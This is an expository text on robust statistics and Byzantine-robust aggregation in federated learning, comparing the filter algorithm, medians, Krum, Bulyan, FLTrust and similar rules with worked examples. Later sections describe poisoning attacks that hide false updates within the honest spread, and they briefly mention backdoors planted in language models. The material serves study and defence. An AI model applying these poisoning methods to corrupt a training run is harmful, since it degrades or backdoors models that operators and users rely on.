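Suppose honest vectors have 10,000 independent coordinates, each normal with standard deviation σ. A typical honest vector lies about 100σ from the centre. An attacker with an α of 10% sends vectors that are σ above the centre in every coordinate. These false vectors are also 100σ from the centre, and no single coordinate looks wrong because nearly a third of honest values are further out.

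The coordinate-by-coordinate median rises by 0.14σ in each coordinate, for a total error of 14σ. The plain mean rises by 0.10σ in each, for a total of 10σ. The mean does slightly better here because the false values are so close to the honest ones, but false vectors farther away could shift it by any amount. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, would be off by about 11σ. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that with d coordinates both kinds of median can err by order α√d, however much data the collector has.

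The attack is easy to detect in the right direction. If the collector adds up each vector's coordinates and divides by 100, the honest totals have a standard deviation of σ, while every false vector's total is 100σ. But the attacker can instead raise some coordinates and lower others in a secret pattern. There are 2^10,000 possible patterns, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so the collector can't check them all.

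Tukey's median takes every direction into account. A point's depth is the smallest number of entries on either side of it, over all directions, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. For normal data its error is of order α, whatever the number of coordinates. But computing it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every data set, and probably none exists. Approximate versions get worse as the number of coordinates grows. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) quotes a complaint Huber made in 1997 about similar methods for regression. He wanted a method that could handle 2,000 entries with 50 variables, which seemed to rule out everything recently proposed.

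### The filter algorithm

Two groups found fast methods in 2016. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* gave one whose error grows only with √log d, where d is the number of coordinates. For 10,000 coordinates, that is a factor of about three. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues gave two methods whose error does not grow with d, in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. One of these, the filter, has become the usual choice in practice.

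The filter relies on a simple fact about averages. If a share α of the vectors moves the mean by δ in some direction, those vectors must lie δ/α from the honest mean in that direction, on average. They therefore add at least

α(δ/α)² = δ²/α

to the average squared distance in that direction. In the example above, δ is 10σ, so the false vectors add 1,000σ², while the honest vectors alone would give about σ². False vectors scattered in random directions wouldn't produce such a large variance, but they would also largely cancel out, so the collector doesn't need to find them.

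The collector can also find the direction with the largest variance without trying directions one by one. The covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together, determines the variance in every direction. Its top eigenvector is the direction with the largest variance, and a computer can find it by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix. The filter works as follows.

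1. Delete any vector that is much further from the rest than an honest vector could plausibly be.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining vectors.
3. Find the direction in which they vary most.
4. If the variance in that direction is no larger than honest vectors would produce, stop and report the mean.
5. Otherwise, remove or down-weight the vectors furthest from the mean in that direction, and return to step 2.

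For normally distributed data, the collector can look in step 5 for a distance beyond which there are several times more vectors than a bell curve predicts. A collector who knows less about the honest data can instead remove extreme vectors at random, each with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean.

Suppose 10,000 devices each report two numbers, and the true value is (0, 0). The 9,000 honest devices have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the 1,000 false ones report values very close to (2, 2). Almost 5% of honest values are at least 2 away from zero, so neither false number is unusual by itself. The mean of all the reports is about (0.2, 0.2), which is 0.28 from the truth.

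Each coordinate has a variance of 1.26, and their covariance is 0.36. The variance along the diagonal is therefore 1.26 + 0.36 = 1.62, compared with 1 for honest data, and the variance perpendicular to it is 0.90. The false reports lie 2.55 from the mean along the diagonal. A bell curve would put about 120 of the 10,000 reports more than 2.5 from the mean in that direction, but about 1,140 are that far away. Removing those 1,140 eliminates all the false reports and about 140 honest ones. The largest variance is then 1.0, so the filter stops, and the new mean is about 0.03 from the truth.

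The attacker can avoid removal by reporting (1, 1) instead. The variance along the diagonal is then only 1.08, which a filter with a limit of 1.1 would accept, but the mean moves by only 0.14. A coordinate-wise median would be off by 0.20. The filter's advantage seems small with two coordinates, but its calculation along the worst direction stays the same with 10,000 coordinates, while the median's error grows to 14.

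### Why it works

The proof has to show that the mean is accurate when the filter stops, and that the filter doesn't remove too many vectors from honest contributors before then.

Suppose first that all the honest vectors are still there and have variance σ² in every direction. Let D be the distance between the average false vector and the average honest one. By the same formula as for masking, the overall variance in the direction that joins them is at least

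(1 − α)σ² + α(1 − α)D².

If the filter stops with a largest variance of (1 + λ)σ², this expression can't exceed that value. The mean has moved by αD, so rearranging gives

αD ≤ σ√(α(α + λ)/(1 − α)).

When α is 10% and λ is 0.1, the limit is 0.15σ. The number of coordinates doesn't appear in the formula, because the filter has checked the direction of largest variance and every other direction has less variance.

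Suppose the variance in some direction is too large. The honest vectors account for only about σ² of it, so most of the excess comes from false ones. Removing vectors at random, with probability proportional to squared distance, therefore eliminates at least as many false vectors as honest ones on average. Only αn of the n vectors are false, so the number of honest vectors removed is limited too. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with probability at least two-thirds, this number never exceeds a small multiple of αn.

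Those losses also cause error. Removing the highest 10% of values in some direction from normally distributed data lowers the mean in that direction by about 0.2σ. In general, the reduction is of order α√log(1/α) times σ. When the collector knows only that the variance is bounded, a small group can affect the mean more, as the charitable gifts showed, and the reduction can be of order √α·σ. The filter's error bounds have the same form. The table omits constant factors, which can be large, and logarithmic factors in the amount of data.

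| Honest vectors | Order of error | At α = 1% | At α = 10% | Vectors needed | With 10,000 coordinates and α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, known covariance | α√log(1/α)·σ | 0.02σ | 0.15σ | d/α² | 1 million |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | √α·σ | 0.10σ | 0.32σ | d/α | 100,000 |

The second error bound is the best possible, up to a constant. For normal data, Tukey's median avoids the factor √log(1/α), but there is evidence that no fast method can avoid it against an attacker who sees and replaces honest entries. The factor is only 1.5 when α is 10% and 2.1 when α is 1%, so a fast method loses little accuracy here.

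### Tests on simulated and genetic data

In their 2018 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on normal data with 100 to 400 coordinates and an α of 10%. They used 1,000 vectors per coordinate, or 400,000 vectors in the largest test. They compared the filter with the plain mean, the geometric median, deletion of distant vectors, and a method that repeatedly fits small random subsets. The errors of all four grew with the number of coordinates. The filter's error was almost the same as the error from averaging only the honest vectors. The other method from 2016 had the second-lowest error.

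Similar tests estimated the covariance matrix instead of the mean, with up to 100 coordinates and an α of 5%. The filter's extra error, compared with an estimate from only the honest vectors, was around 0.0001 in the larger tests, while the other 2016 method's was between 0.1 and 2.

They also revisited a well-known study of the genes of about 1,400 Europeans. Plotting each person along the two directions in which the genetic data vary most produces something close to a map of Europe. The researchers reduced the data to 20 coordinates and added false points, which ruined the map. Deleting distant points didn't restore it, but the filter mostly did. The filter also removed some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Turkey had only four people in the data, and a small group of honest contributors who all differ from everyone else in the same way looks much like a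 coordinated attack.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the false data themselves. They saw the same pattern with several kinds of false data, though none seems to have been chosen by searching for the filter's weak points. With the cutoffs from the original theory, the filter often removed nothing, so the researchers adjusted the cutoff until the filter discarded between half and one and a half times the expected share of false vectors. This requires a reasonable estimate of α.

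### What the filter needs

The collector has to know how much honest vectors vary. If the assumed variance is too low, the filter keeps deleting honest vectors, and if it is too high, false ones get through. The 2018 version for data of bounded variance stops once the largest variance is at most 9σ². When α is 10%, that lets an attacker move the mean by up to about 0.95σ. For normal data, the collector could first estimate the covariance matrix robustly, but that takes on the order of d²/α² vectors. With 10,000 coordinates and an α of 10%, that is on the order of ten billion.

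The filter also needs far more vectors than coordinates. Among 10,000 honest normal vectors with 10,000 coordinates, the variance in some direction will be about 4σ² by chance. With only 100 such vectors it will be about 121σ², so a large variance is no longer a sign of an attack. The collector needs fewer vectors if only a few coordinates of the true mean are non-zero. In *Robust Sparse Mean Estimation via Incremental Learning*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023) first pick out those coordinates (four of 500 in one simulation) with a fast, rough method and then apply a robust method to them alone.

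The share of false vectors has to be well below one half. In *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) study methods that gradually reduce the weight of suspicious vectors. Their guarantees require the collector to trim slightly more than the share of false vectors, but less than a third of the total weight. Their simulations showed the same limit. They cite earlier work showing that, at one third or above, such methods can settle on weights arbitrarily far from the best ones.

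Not knowing α exactly is less of a problem for the estimate itself. The 2016 paper suggests running the algorithm with a range of values and testing the results against one another. It is much harder to say how accurate the result is. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, consider normal data when the collector knows only that α is at most 5%. The smallest region that reliably contains the true mean has a width of order

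1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/α).

Even if every entry is honest, the region's width shrinks extremely slowly as vectors are added. A collector with a million vectors per coordinate would need 10^24 per coordinate to halve it. Computing a narrow region also appears impractical when there are many coordinates. Someone who doesn't know α can therefore have an accurate average without being able to show that it is accurate.

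### Faster methods and weaker attackers

In the worst case, the original filter needs about as many rounds as there are coordinates, so its running time grows as nd². Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, reduced this to roughly nd, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on α. That is about the time it takes to read the data. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the mean and looks for weights on the vectors that make the variance around the guess small. If such weights exist, they give a good estimate. If not, the calculation gives a direction in which to move the guess. The algorithm improves the worst-case guarantee more than everyday speed, because on real data the randomised filter usually finishes within a few rounds.

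Simpler methods also work. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the largest variance. It proves that the mean is accurate wherever this search settles, so the search can't get stuck at a bad solution. However, the guarantee allows for on the order of n²d⁴ steps, which is far too many to be useful in practice. Oliveira and colleagues analyse four methods of this kind that need only one top eigenvector per step. If the covariance is known or the variance is the same in every direction, these methods achieve the best possible order of error, even when the collector doesn't know how common extreme honest values are. Otherwise the error has an extra term of order √α.

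Attackers with less freedom do less harm. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) considers false entries that have the same random variation as honest ones, but around centres the attacker chose without seeing the data. With this kind of attacker, more data can drive the error to zero. The attacker can't use the attack with two overlapping bell curves, which in general keeps the error above zero, because that attack needs false entries with a specially shaped distribution that this attacker can't produce.

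### When most of the vectors are false

When honest vectors are a minority, groups of false ones can look as convincing as the honest group, as can happen with malicious crowd workers. But the collector can still produce a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the true average. A candidate qualifies only if a share h of the data looks like honest vectors centred on it, where h = 1 − α is the honest share. Candidates that are far apart can't have many of these vectors in common, so their number is at most a small multiple of 1/h.

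For normal data, fast algorithms can produce a list of order 1/h candidates, with the best one within order √log(1/h)·σ of the truth. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list allows any desired accuracy. For an error of at most rσ, the list needs about

L = exp(C log²(1/h)/r²)

candidates, where C is an unspecified constant. The number of coordinates doesn't matter. If C is one and h is 25%, an error of 0.5σ takes about 2,200 candidates, but an error of 0.1σ takes a number with more than 80 digits. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can do with a much shorter list.

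A few trusted vectors are enough to choose from the list, much as a manager's own ratings can identify the honest group among crowd workers. The choice takes on the order of log(L)/r² trusted vectors, or about 31 for an error of 0.5σ if the constants are again one. With 10,000 coordinates, averaging trusted vectors alone would take about 40,000 to reach the same accuracy. The saving is theoretical for now, because the algorithm's guarantee also requires more than e^L unvetted vectors, a number with more than 900 digits when there are about 2,200 candidates.

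## Aggregation rules for federated learning

The filter algorithm needs far more vectors than coordinates, but federated learning usually has far fewer. A server may receive 100 updates in a round, each with millions of coordinates. Most federated systems therefore use simpler rules that work with few clients but allow larger errors.

### How one client can choose the average

In each training round, n clients train the current model, θ, on their own data and return the updates x₁ to xₙ. The server combines these with an aggregation rule, R, and calculates

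new θ = θ + η × R(x₁, …, xₙ),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model has only two adjustable numbers, and six honest clients send these updates:

A (1, 2), B (2, 4), C (3, 1), D (3, 3), E (4, 2), F (11, 0).

F is as honest as the others but has unusual data. The average of the six is (4, 2). An attacker controls a seventh client, G. To make the plain average of all seven equal any vector U, G sends

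7U − (the sum of the honest updates).

If the attacker wants (−4, −2), which moves the model just as far in the opposite direction, G sends (−52, −26). *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that the same attack works against any weighted average with fixed, non-zero weights. The attacker has to know the honest updates to hit an exact target, but can wreck the model without knowing them by sending a huge update.

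### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each component separately. The first components in the example are −52, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 11, so the result's first component is 3. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each component and averages the rest, where f is the number of Byzantine clients to guard against. Both are fast. With n clients and d components, the median takes time proportional to nd, and the trimmed mean takes slightly longer because it sorts the values.

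*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses the trimmed mean and the median for clients with similar data. If each client has m examples and a fraction α of clients are malicious, the trimmed mean's error is of order α/√m plus ordinary sampling error. The median has an extra error of order 1/m, because the median of skewed data differs from the mean. With 100 examples per client and an α of 10%, α/√m and 1/m are both 0.01. With 10,000 examples per client, 1/m is a tenth of α/√m.

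As in the previous section, small errors in many components add up. If the server can bound only the variance in each direction, both rules can do worse than the best possible rule by a factor of √d, where d is the number of components, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For a model with a million components, that is a factor of 1,000.

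The server can approximate the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) with Weiszfeld's algorithm. It starts with a guess, weights each update by one over its distance from the guess, takes the weighted average as the next guess, and repeats. In the example, the guesses settle at (2.83, 2.14), where D has about 70 times G's weight. A few repeats are often enough, and *FedSECA* (2024) used three in its experiments.

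*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) adapts the geometric median so that the server never sees individual updates. This takes about three times as much communication as plain averaging. An attacker who controls less than half of the total weight can't move the result arbitrarily far, and the server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious. But the clients have to take part in the calculation, and the guarantee fails if a malicious client cheats while doing so.

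### Choosing updates by distance

A server could also pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two attackers working together can defeat this rule. One sends a very distant update, which moves the overall average away from the honest clients, and the other sends that average. The average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks the second attacker's update.

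Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, avoids this by ignoring distant updates. Each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server uses the update with the lowest score. In the example, with f = 1, D has the lowest score, 5 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 13, so Krum returns (3, 3). The guarantee requires n > 2f + 2. Krum compares every pair of updates, so with 100 clients it takes roughly 100 times as long as the coordinate-wise median.

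Krum uses one client's update and discards the rest, so its result is about as noisy as a single client's. Multi-Krum reduces the noise by averaging the m updates with the lowest scores, often with m = n − f.

Both rules can miss a large change in a single component. Suppose honest updates have a million components, each with a standard deviation of σ. Two honest updates are then about 1,414σ apart. If an attacker copies an honest update and adds 100σ to one component, the altered copy is about 1,418σ from the other honest updates, so its score hardly changes.

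*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) describes this weakness and proposes Bulyan to fix it. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly, each time removing the update it selects from the pool, until it has selected n − 2f updates. For each component, it then averages the n − 4f values closest to the median, which excludes the extra 100σ. With 100 clients and f = 10, it keeps 80 updates and averages 60 values per component. Bulyan takes time proportional to n²d and needs at least 4f + 3 clients, so it can't handle an α of 25% or more. It also discards so much honest information that training is slower when nobody attacks.

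### Limiting length and using trusted data

Clipping, or norm bounding, shrinks any update longer than a limit L to length L, then averages the updates. It takes little more computation than a plain average. If all honest updates are shorter than L, replacing a share α of them with false ones can move the average by at most 2αL. However, the attacker can push the average in the same direction every round. Clipping gives little protection if L is too high and shrinks honest updates like F's if L is too low.

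Centred clipping measures each update's distance from the server's current estimate of the average instead of from zero. The server pulls any update beyond a set distance back to that distance, averages all the updates to get a better estimate, and repeats. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) prove that this is equivalent to Huber's estimator applied to whole vectors.

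In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset each round to produce a reference update. It weights each client by the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the reference, or by zero if the cosine is negative. It also rescales every update to the reference's length. If the reference in the example were (4, 2), F would get a weight of 0.89 and G would get zero, and the result would be (3.39, 2.36).

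FLTrust takes time proportional to nd, plus the server's own training, and it can work even when most clients are malicious. Its weakness is that it relies on the server's reference update. An honest client whose kind of data is missing from the server's dataset may get little or no weight, and an attacker can get a high weight by staying close to the reference direction. If the reference were perfect, the server could use it alone and ignore the clients.

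### Two attacks on the same seven clients

The table shows what each rule returns when G sends a huge update, (−52, −26), and when G sends the honest average with its signs reversed, (−4, −2). The error is each result's distance from the honest average, (4, 2).

| Rule | Result for (−52, −26) | Error | Result for (−4, −2) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (−4, −2) | 8.94 | (2.86, 1.43) | 1.28 |
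| Coordinate-wise median | (3, 2) | 1.00 | (3, 2) | 1.00 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | (2.6, 1.6) | 1.46 | (2.6, 1.6) | 1.46 |
| Geometric median | (2.83, 2.14) | 1.18 | (2.85, 2.10) | 1.16 |
| Krum | (3, 3) | 1.41 | (3, 3) | 1.41 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping six | (4, 2) | 0 | (1.5, 1.67) | 2.52 |
| Clipping to length 5 | (1.93, 1.39) | 2.15 | (2, 1.43) | 2.08 |

Every robust rule does far better than the mean against the huge update, but only the two medians beat the mean against the reversed update. Multi-Krum has the largest error there because it keeps G, with a score of 245, and drops F, with a score of 288. An attacker can therefore look more normal than an honest client with unusual data, though one small example can't show which rule is best in general.

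### The robustness coefficient

A fairer comparison looks at each rule's worst case. The robustness coefficient, κ, is the smallest number for which

(distance from the result to the honest average)² ≤ κ × (honest spread)²

holds for every possible set of updates and every choice of which f clients are Byzantine. The squared honest spread is the average squared distance of honest updates from their own average. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced guarantees of this form, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, defined κ as the smallest constant that works.

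No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose f = 10 and, of 100 clients, 90 send 0 and ten send 1. If the ten that sent 1 are malicious, the honest updates have no spread, so any rule with a finite κ must return 0. But the malicious clients could instead be ten of those that sent 0. The honest updates are then 80 zeros and ten ones, with an average of 0.111 and a squared spread of 0.099. The rule receives the same updates in both cases, so it still returns 0. Its squared error is 0.0123, which is 0.125 times the squared spread, and 0.125 is f/(n − 2f) for these values.

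The next table gives the known bounds on κ for these numbers of clients. The bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum come from Bareilles and colleagues. The other upper bounds come from formulas that Wang and colleagues collected. The upper bound for centred clipping assumes that the server can set the limit correctly.

| Rule, with n = 100 and f = 10 | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.125 | |
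| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0.84 |
| Centred clipping | 0.125 | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping 90 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |

These bounds prove that the trimmed mean has a better worst case than Krum or either median. The ranges for Krum and Multi-Krum overlap, so the bounds don't prove that Multi-Krum is better, although it usually performs better in experiments. Bareilles and colleagues describe their proof that Multi-Krum is robust as the first, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related guarantee for a slightly modified version.

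The lower bound of 1.2 comes from an evenly divided group. Suppose 49 clients send 1 and 51 send 0, and ten of the zeros are false. The honest clients' average is 0.54, but Krum and both medians return 0. A single false client can change the result in such a group, so κ for these rules is at least 0.98 even when f = 1, while the limit for any rule falls to 0.01. The library example shows the same weakness.

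Wang and colleagues object that distant false updates bias centred clipping even if it starts from the true average. By their formula, if 10% of updates are false and all lie in the same direction, the squared error is 0.125 times the squared honest spread. No rule can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, but the bias is a reason to look for one that handles obvious outliers better. Their own rule gives full weight to updates within a cutoff distance and none to those beyond it. In a test with ten honest clients around (0, 0) and nine false ones around (10, 10), it settled near the honest average and centred clipping did not. An attacker could avoid this defence by keeping false updates within the cutoff.

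The honest spread depends on the number of components, although that number doesn't appear in any of the κ formulas. With 10,000 components that each have a standard deviation of σ, even a κ of 0.125 allows an error of 35σ.

### Why clients with different data make the problem harder

The clients in a federated system rarely have similar data. One hospital may treat mostly children, and one phone's owner may write in a language that few others use. Honest clients' updates therefore differ even if each client trains on all its data without random error. In the seven-client example, F alone raises the squared honest spread from 2.1 to 12.3, which makes any guarantee based on κ about six times weaker.

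More training doesn't remove this error. Allouah and colleagues measure training progress by the gradient, or slope, of the honest clients' average loss, which is zero when no small change to the model would reduce that loss. After many rounds, their upper bound on the squared gradient approaches 4κG², where G² limits how much the honest clients' own gradients differ. If all clients have the same data, G is zero and the bound approaches zero. Otherwise some error can remain however long training continues, and earlier work shows that this is true of every aggregation rule.

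Discarding unusual updates can also do harm when nobody attacks. If a server leaves out F in every round, the model learns little from F's data and may work badly for people like F's owner. A server can't avoid this just by looking for tight clusters of updates. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that honest updates may be scattered while a coordinated group of false ones forms a dense cluster.

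### Averaging neighbours and past rounds

Bucketing reduces the honest spread before the server applies a robust rule. As in the median of means, the server averages small random groups, called buckets, and applies the rule to the averages. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) used an early version, the geometric median of group averages. Buckets of two halve the squared honest spread on average. But with 100 clients in pairs, 25 false updates can spoil half of the 50 buckets, so a rule with a breakdown point of one half can fail at an α of 25%.

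Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed, replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. This takes time proportional to n²d, about the same as Krum. If the original rule has coefficient κ, the combination has one of at most

8f(κ + 1) / (n − f).

For Krum with 100 clients and f = 1, mixing lowers the upper bound from 5.9 to 0.56. With f = 10, the bound rises slightly, from 6.6 to 6.7, but mixing may still help in practice. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, where clients' data differed greatly and four of the 17 clients were Byzantine, mixing improved the worst result over five attacks for all four rules tested and did better than bucketing each time.

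The seven-client example shows both outcomes. When G sends (−52, −26), every honest client leaves G out of its average, so all six mixed updates equal (4, 2) and Krum's error is zero. When G sends (−4, −2), A, B and C are closer to G than to F, so they leave out F. Krum then returns (1.5, 1.67), and mixing increases its error from 1.41 to 2.52.

Honest updates also differ because each client usually trains on a small random batch of its data. Momentum reduces this part of the spread by averaging over many rounds. Instead of its latest gradient, g, each honest client sends

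m = β × (previous m) + (1 − β) × g.

With β = 0.9, momentum shrinks independent random errors to about 23% of their original size, which makes malicious updates harder to disguise as random variation. But momentum does not remove differences that persist from round to round. F's data are unusual in every round, so F's average stays unusual. Allouah and colleagues' guarantee for momentum therefore still contains an error proportional to κG². Momentum also suits hospitals that take part in every round better than phones that the server selects once a month, because a phone's previous m may be badly out of date.

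### Are new rules needed?

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* that new rules aren't needed. They say that attackers keep defeating such rules, and that many of them require a clean dataset that servers rarely have. A server usually doesn't know what its clients' data look like, and collecting samples from them would undermine the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide.

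FoundationFL adds artificial updates to those sent by clients, then applies an ordinary trimmed mean or median. The server first builds two extreme vectors from the highest and lowest values of each component across the clients' updates. It measures how far each update is from the ​closer of these two vectors, then adds several copies of the update with the greatest distance. In tests on six datasets with 12 attacks, FoundationFL did better than existing robust methods.

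The copies make the updates look more alike but contain no new information. When G sends (−4, −2) in the seven-client example, the server copies B. Three copies move the coordinate-wise median from (3, 2) to (2, 2.5), which doubles its error. Fang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the rule and every client's update but not the artificial ones. But such an attacker could work out which update the server will copy.

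The bounds on κ give a better reason to doubt that new rules are worth much. With 100 clients and f = 10, the trimmed mean's κ is at most 0.84, and no rule can go below 0.125. Even a perfect rule could therefore reduce worst-case error by at most a factor of 2.6 compared with the trimmed mean. Cutting the number of Byzantine clients from ten to five lowers the minimum κ from 0.125 to 0.056. A new rule could still do better against common attacks or treat unusual honest clients more fairly, but to improve much on the worst case, it has to use information that the updates alone don't contain.

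Two designs from 2026 use such information. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes BR-DRAG, which needs a small trusted dataset, as FLTrust does. When updates diverge from the reference, BR-DRAG turns them towards it, more strongly the more they diverge, instead of ignoring them. This keeps part of what an unusual honest client has learned, but BR-DRAG depends on a good reference as much as FLTrust does.

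Zhang and colleagues' EnCAgg uses a few clients that the server already knows are honest. It reduces each update to the two directions in which the updates vary most, then finds the cluster around the known clients. A small model generates artificial points along the edge of that cluster. These points can link the cluster to honest clients slightly further out, so the server keeps them too. This deals directly with clients like F, but someone must vet the known clients, and an attacker might hide changes in directions the server doesn't examine.

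In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) propose a third design, CRAFT. The server compresses each update with some loss of detail and measures how it changes, for example in direction and file size. It then combines the updates using a coordinate-wise median that gives less weight to those that respond differently from the majority. With nine malicious clients out of 25, CRAFT was the most accurate method in seven of 18 tests and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. But all the clients in these tests had similar data, and updates from a client like F might respond to compression as unusually as an attacker's would.

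## Attacks on federated learning and their size in practice

In the seven-client example, Multi-Krum kept the attacker's reversed update and dropped the update from an honest client with unusual data. The first robust rules handled huge or random updates well, so researchers designed false updates that stay within the range of honest ones. A rule can't remove these false updates without also removing honest ones. Fang and colleagues point out that false updates are easier to hide when clients have different data.

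### Hiding within the honest spread

In one component of an update, the honest values might be normally distributed with standard deviation σ and a mean of only 0.2σ, because clients differ from one another much more than any of them moves the model in a round. If 20% of clients are malicious and all send −0.8σ, the median of all the values is −0.12σ and the model moves slightly the wrong way, whereas the plain mean would be zero. The attackers have shifted the median by 0.32σ, the most that added entries can achieve at this α. Their value isn't unusual, since about 16% of honest values are even lower.

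Rules that compare whole updates have the same weakness. If an update has d such components, two honest updates are typically about 1.41σ√d apart. If an attacker sends the honest mean minus 0.5σ in every component, that update is only 1.12σ√d from a typical honest one. Krum therefore scores the false update better than the honest ones, and the model moves by −0.3σ in each component instead of 0.2σ.

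A much smaller bias can also do harm if it points the same way in every round. With 50 honest clients, the average has a random error of about 0.14σ per round. These errors partly cancel, so after 500 rounds they add up to about 3.2σ, whereas a constant bias of 0.05σ adds up to 25σ. Real training limits this drift because honest clients compute each update from the damaged model, so their updates counteract the bias. The model tends to settle where the two balance, which may be well short of its best accuracy.

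### What three early attacks require

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) describe three influential attacks that work this way in *Back to the Drawing Board*. The first, *A Little Is Enough* (2019), estimates the mean and standard deviation of each component of the honest updates. Every malicious client then sends the mean shifted by a small multiple of the standard deviation. The attacker doesn't need to know the server's aggregation rule. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) say in *XFED* that the attack assumes access to every honest update, but Shejwalkar and colleagues say it uses whichever updates are available.

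Minghong Fang and colleagues published the second attack in 2020. The attacker works out which way the honest average would move each model parameter, reverses that direction, and looks for a large step that the server's aggregation rule will still accept. This requires knowing the rule. In its strongest form, the attack also requires access to all the honest clients' data.

Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr published the third attack in 2021. The attacker chooses a direction suited to the dataset and searches for the largest step in that direction that will get past the aggregation rule. One version, for attackers who don't know the rule, keeps the false update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The attacker needs only a sample of honest updates, which they can compute from the real data of hijacked clients.

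### Lower accuracy or a hidden behaviour

All three attacks are untargeted, meaning they try to make the model worse for everyone. A small loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time. If a model could have reached 85% accuracy but an attack holds it at 80%, the operator may conclude that 80% is the best it can do. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a company might attack a competitor's model for this reason.

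Other attacks leave overall accuracy unchanged and make the model misclassify only a few cases, such as one particular photograph or every car with stripes in the background. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single malicious client made a model misclassify a chosen example every time under plain averaging. In another, a backdoor in a next-word prediction model worked more than 90% of the time.

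These narrow attacks can succeed with far fewer clients, for the same reason that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a language model. Tests of overall accuracy can't show that a system is safe from them.

### False data instead of false updates

A company can make it hard for users to alter the software that computes updates, but it can't easily stop them from giving that software false data. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) notes that anyone who can send arbitrary updates can reproduce the effect of any false dataset by computing the updates it would produce. It is less obvious whether false data can reproduce the effect of arbitrary updates.

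Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove it for a form of personalised federated learning. Each client n has its own model, θₙ, alongside the shared model, ρ. Training looks for the models that minimise

Σ errorₙ(θₙ) + λ Σ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²,

where errorₙ measures how badly θₙ fits client n's data, and λ sets how strongly training pulls the personal models towards the shared one.

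The theorem has three main conditions. The error functions must be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. A client who supplies enough data generated by one model must end up with a personal model close to that model, whatever the other clients send. The false updates must settle to a fixed value, with a constant learning rate. Under these conditions, if such updates could bring the shared model to some target, a false dataset exists that brings it as close to that target as the attacker likes.

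Suppose each model is a single slope. With the squared penalty above, the shared slope is the average of the personal ones. Ten honest clients have enough data to keep their slopes at 2, and an attacker wants the shared slope to be 1. The attacker's own slope must then be 11 × 1 − 10 × 2 = −9. An attacker who controls the software can report −9 directly. Otherwise, the attacker can enter many points on the line y = −9x, and the genuine software will fit and report a slope close to −9.

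For linear regression, one false point can be enough, but in a large system it has to be so extreme that a simple outlier check might catch it. The attacker can use ordinary-sized points instead, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of clients. In a test with handwritten digits, Farhadkhani and colleagues tried to make the shared model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, and found 2,000 fabricated examples effective against 60,000 honest ones. Their attack with false updates failed when they replaced the squared distance in the penalty with the plain distance, which makes the shared model behave more like a geometric median.

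The theorem means that the limits on what a server can guarantee against false updates also apply when every client runs genuine software. If F of N clients are malicious, no method can guarantee an error smaller than F/(N − F) times the largest difference between two honest clients' preferred models. With ten malicious clients out of 100, this bound is about 11% of that difference.

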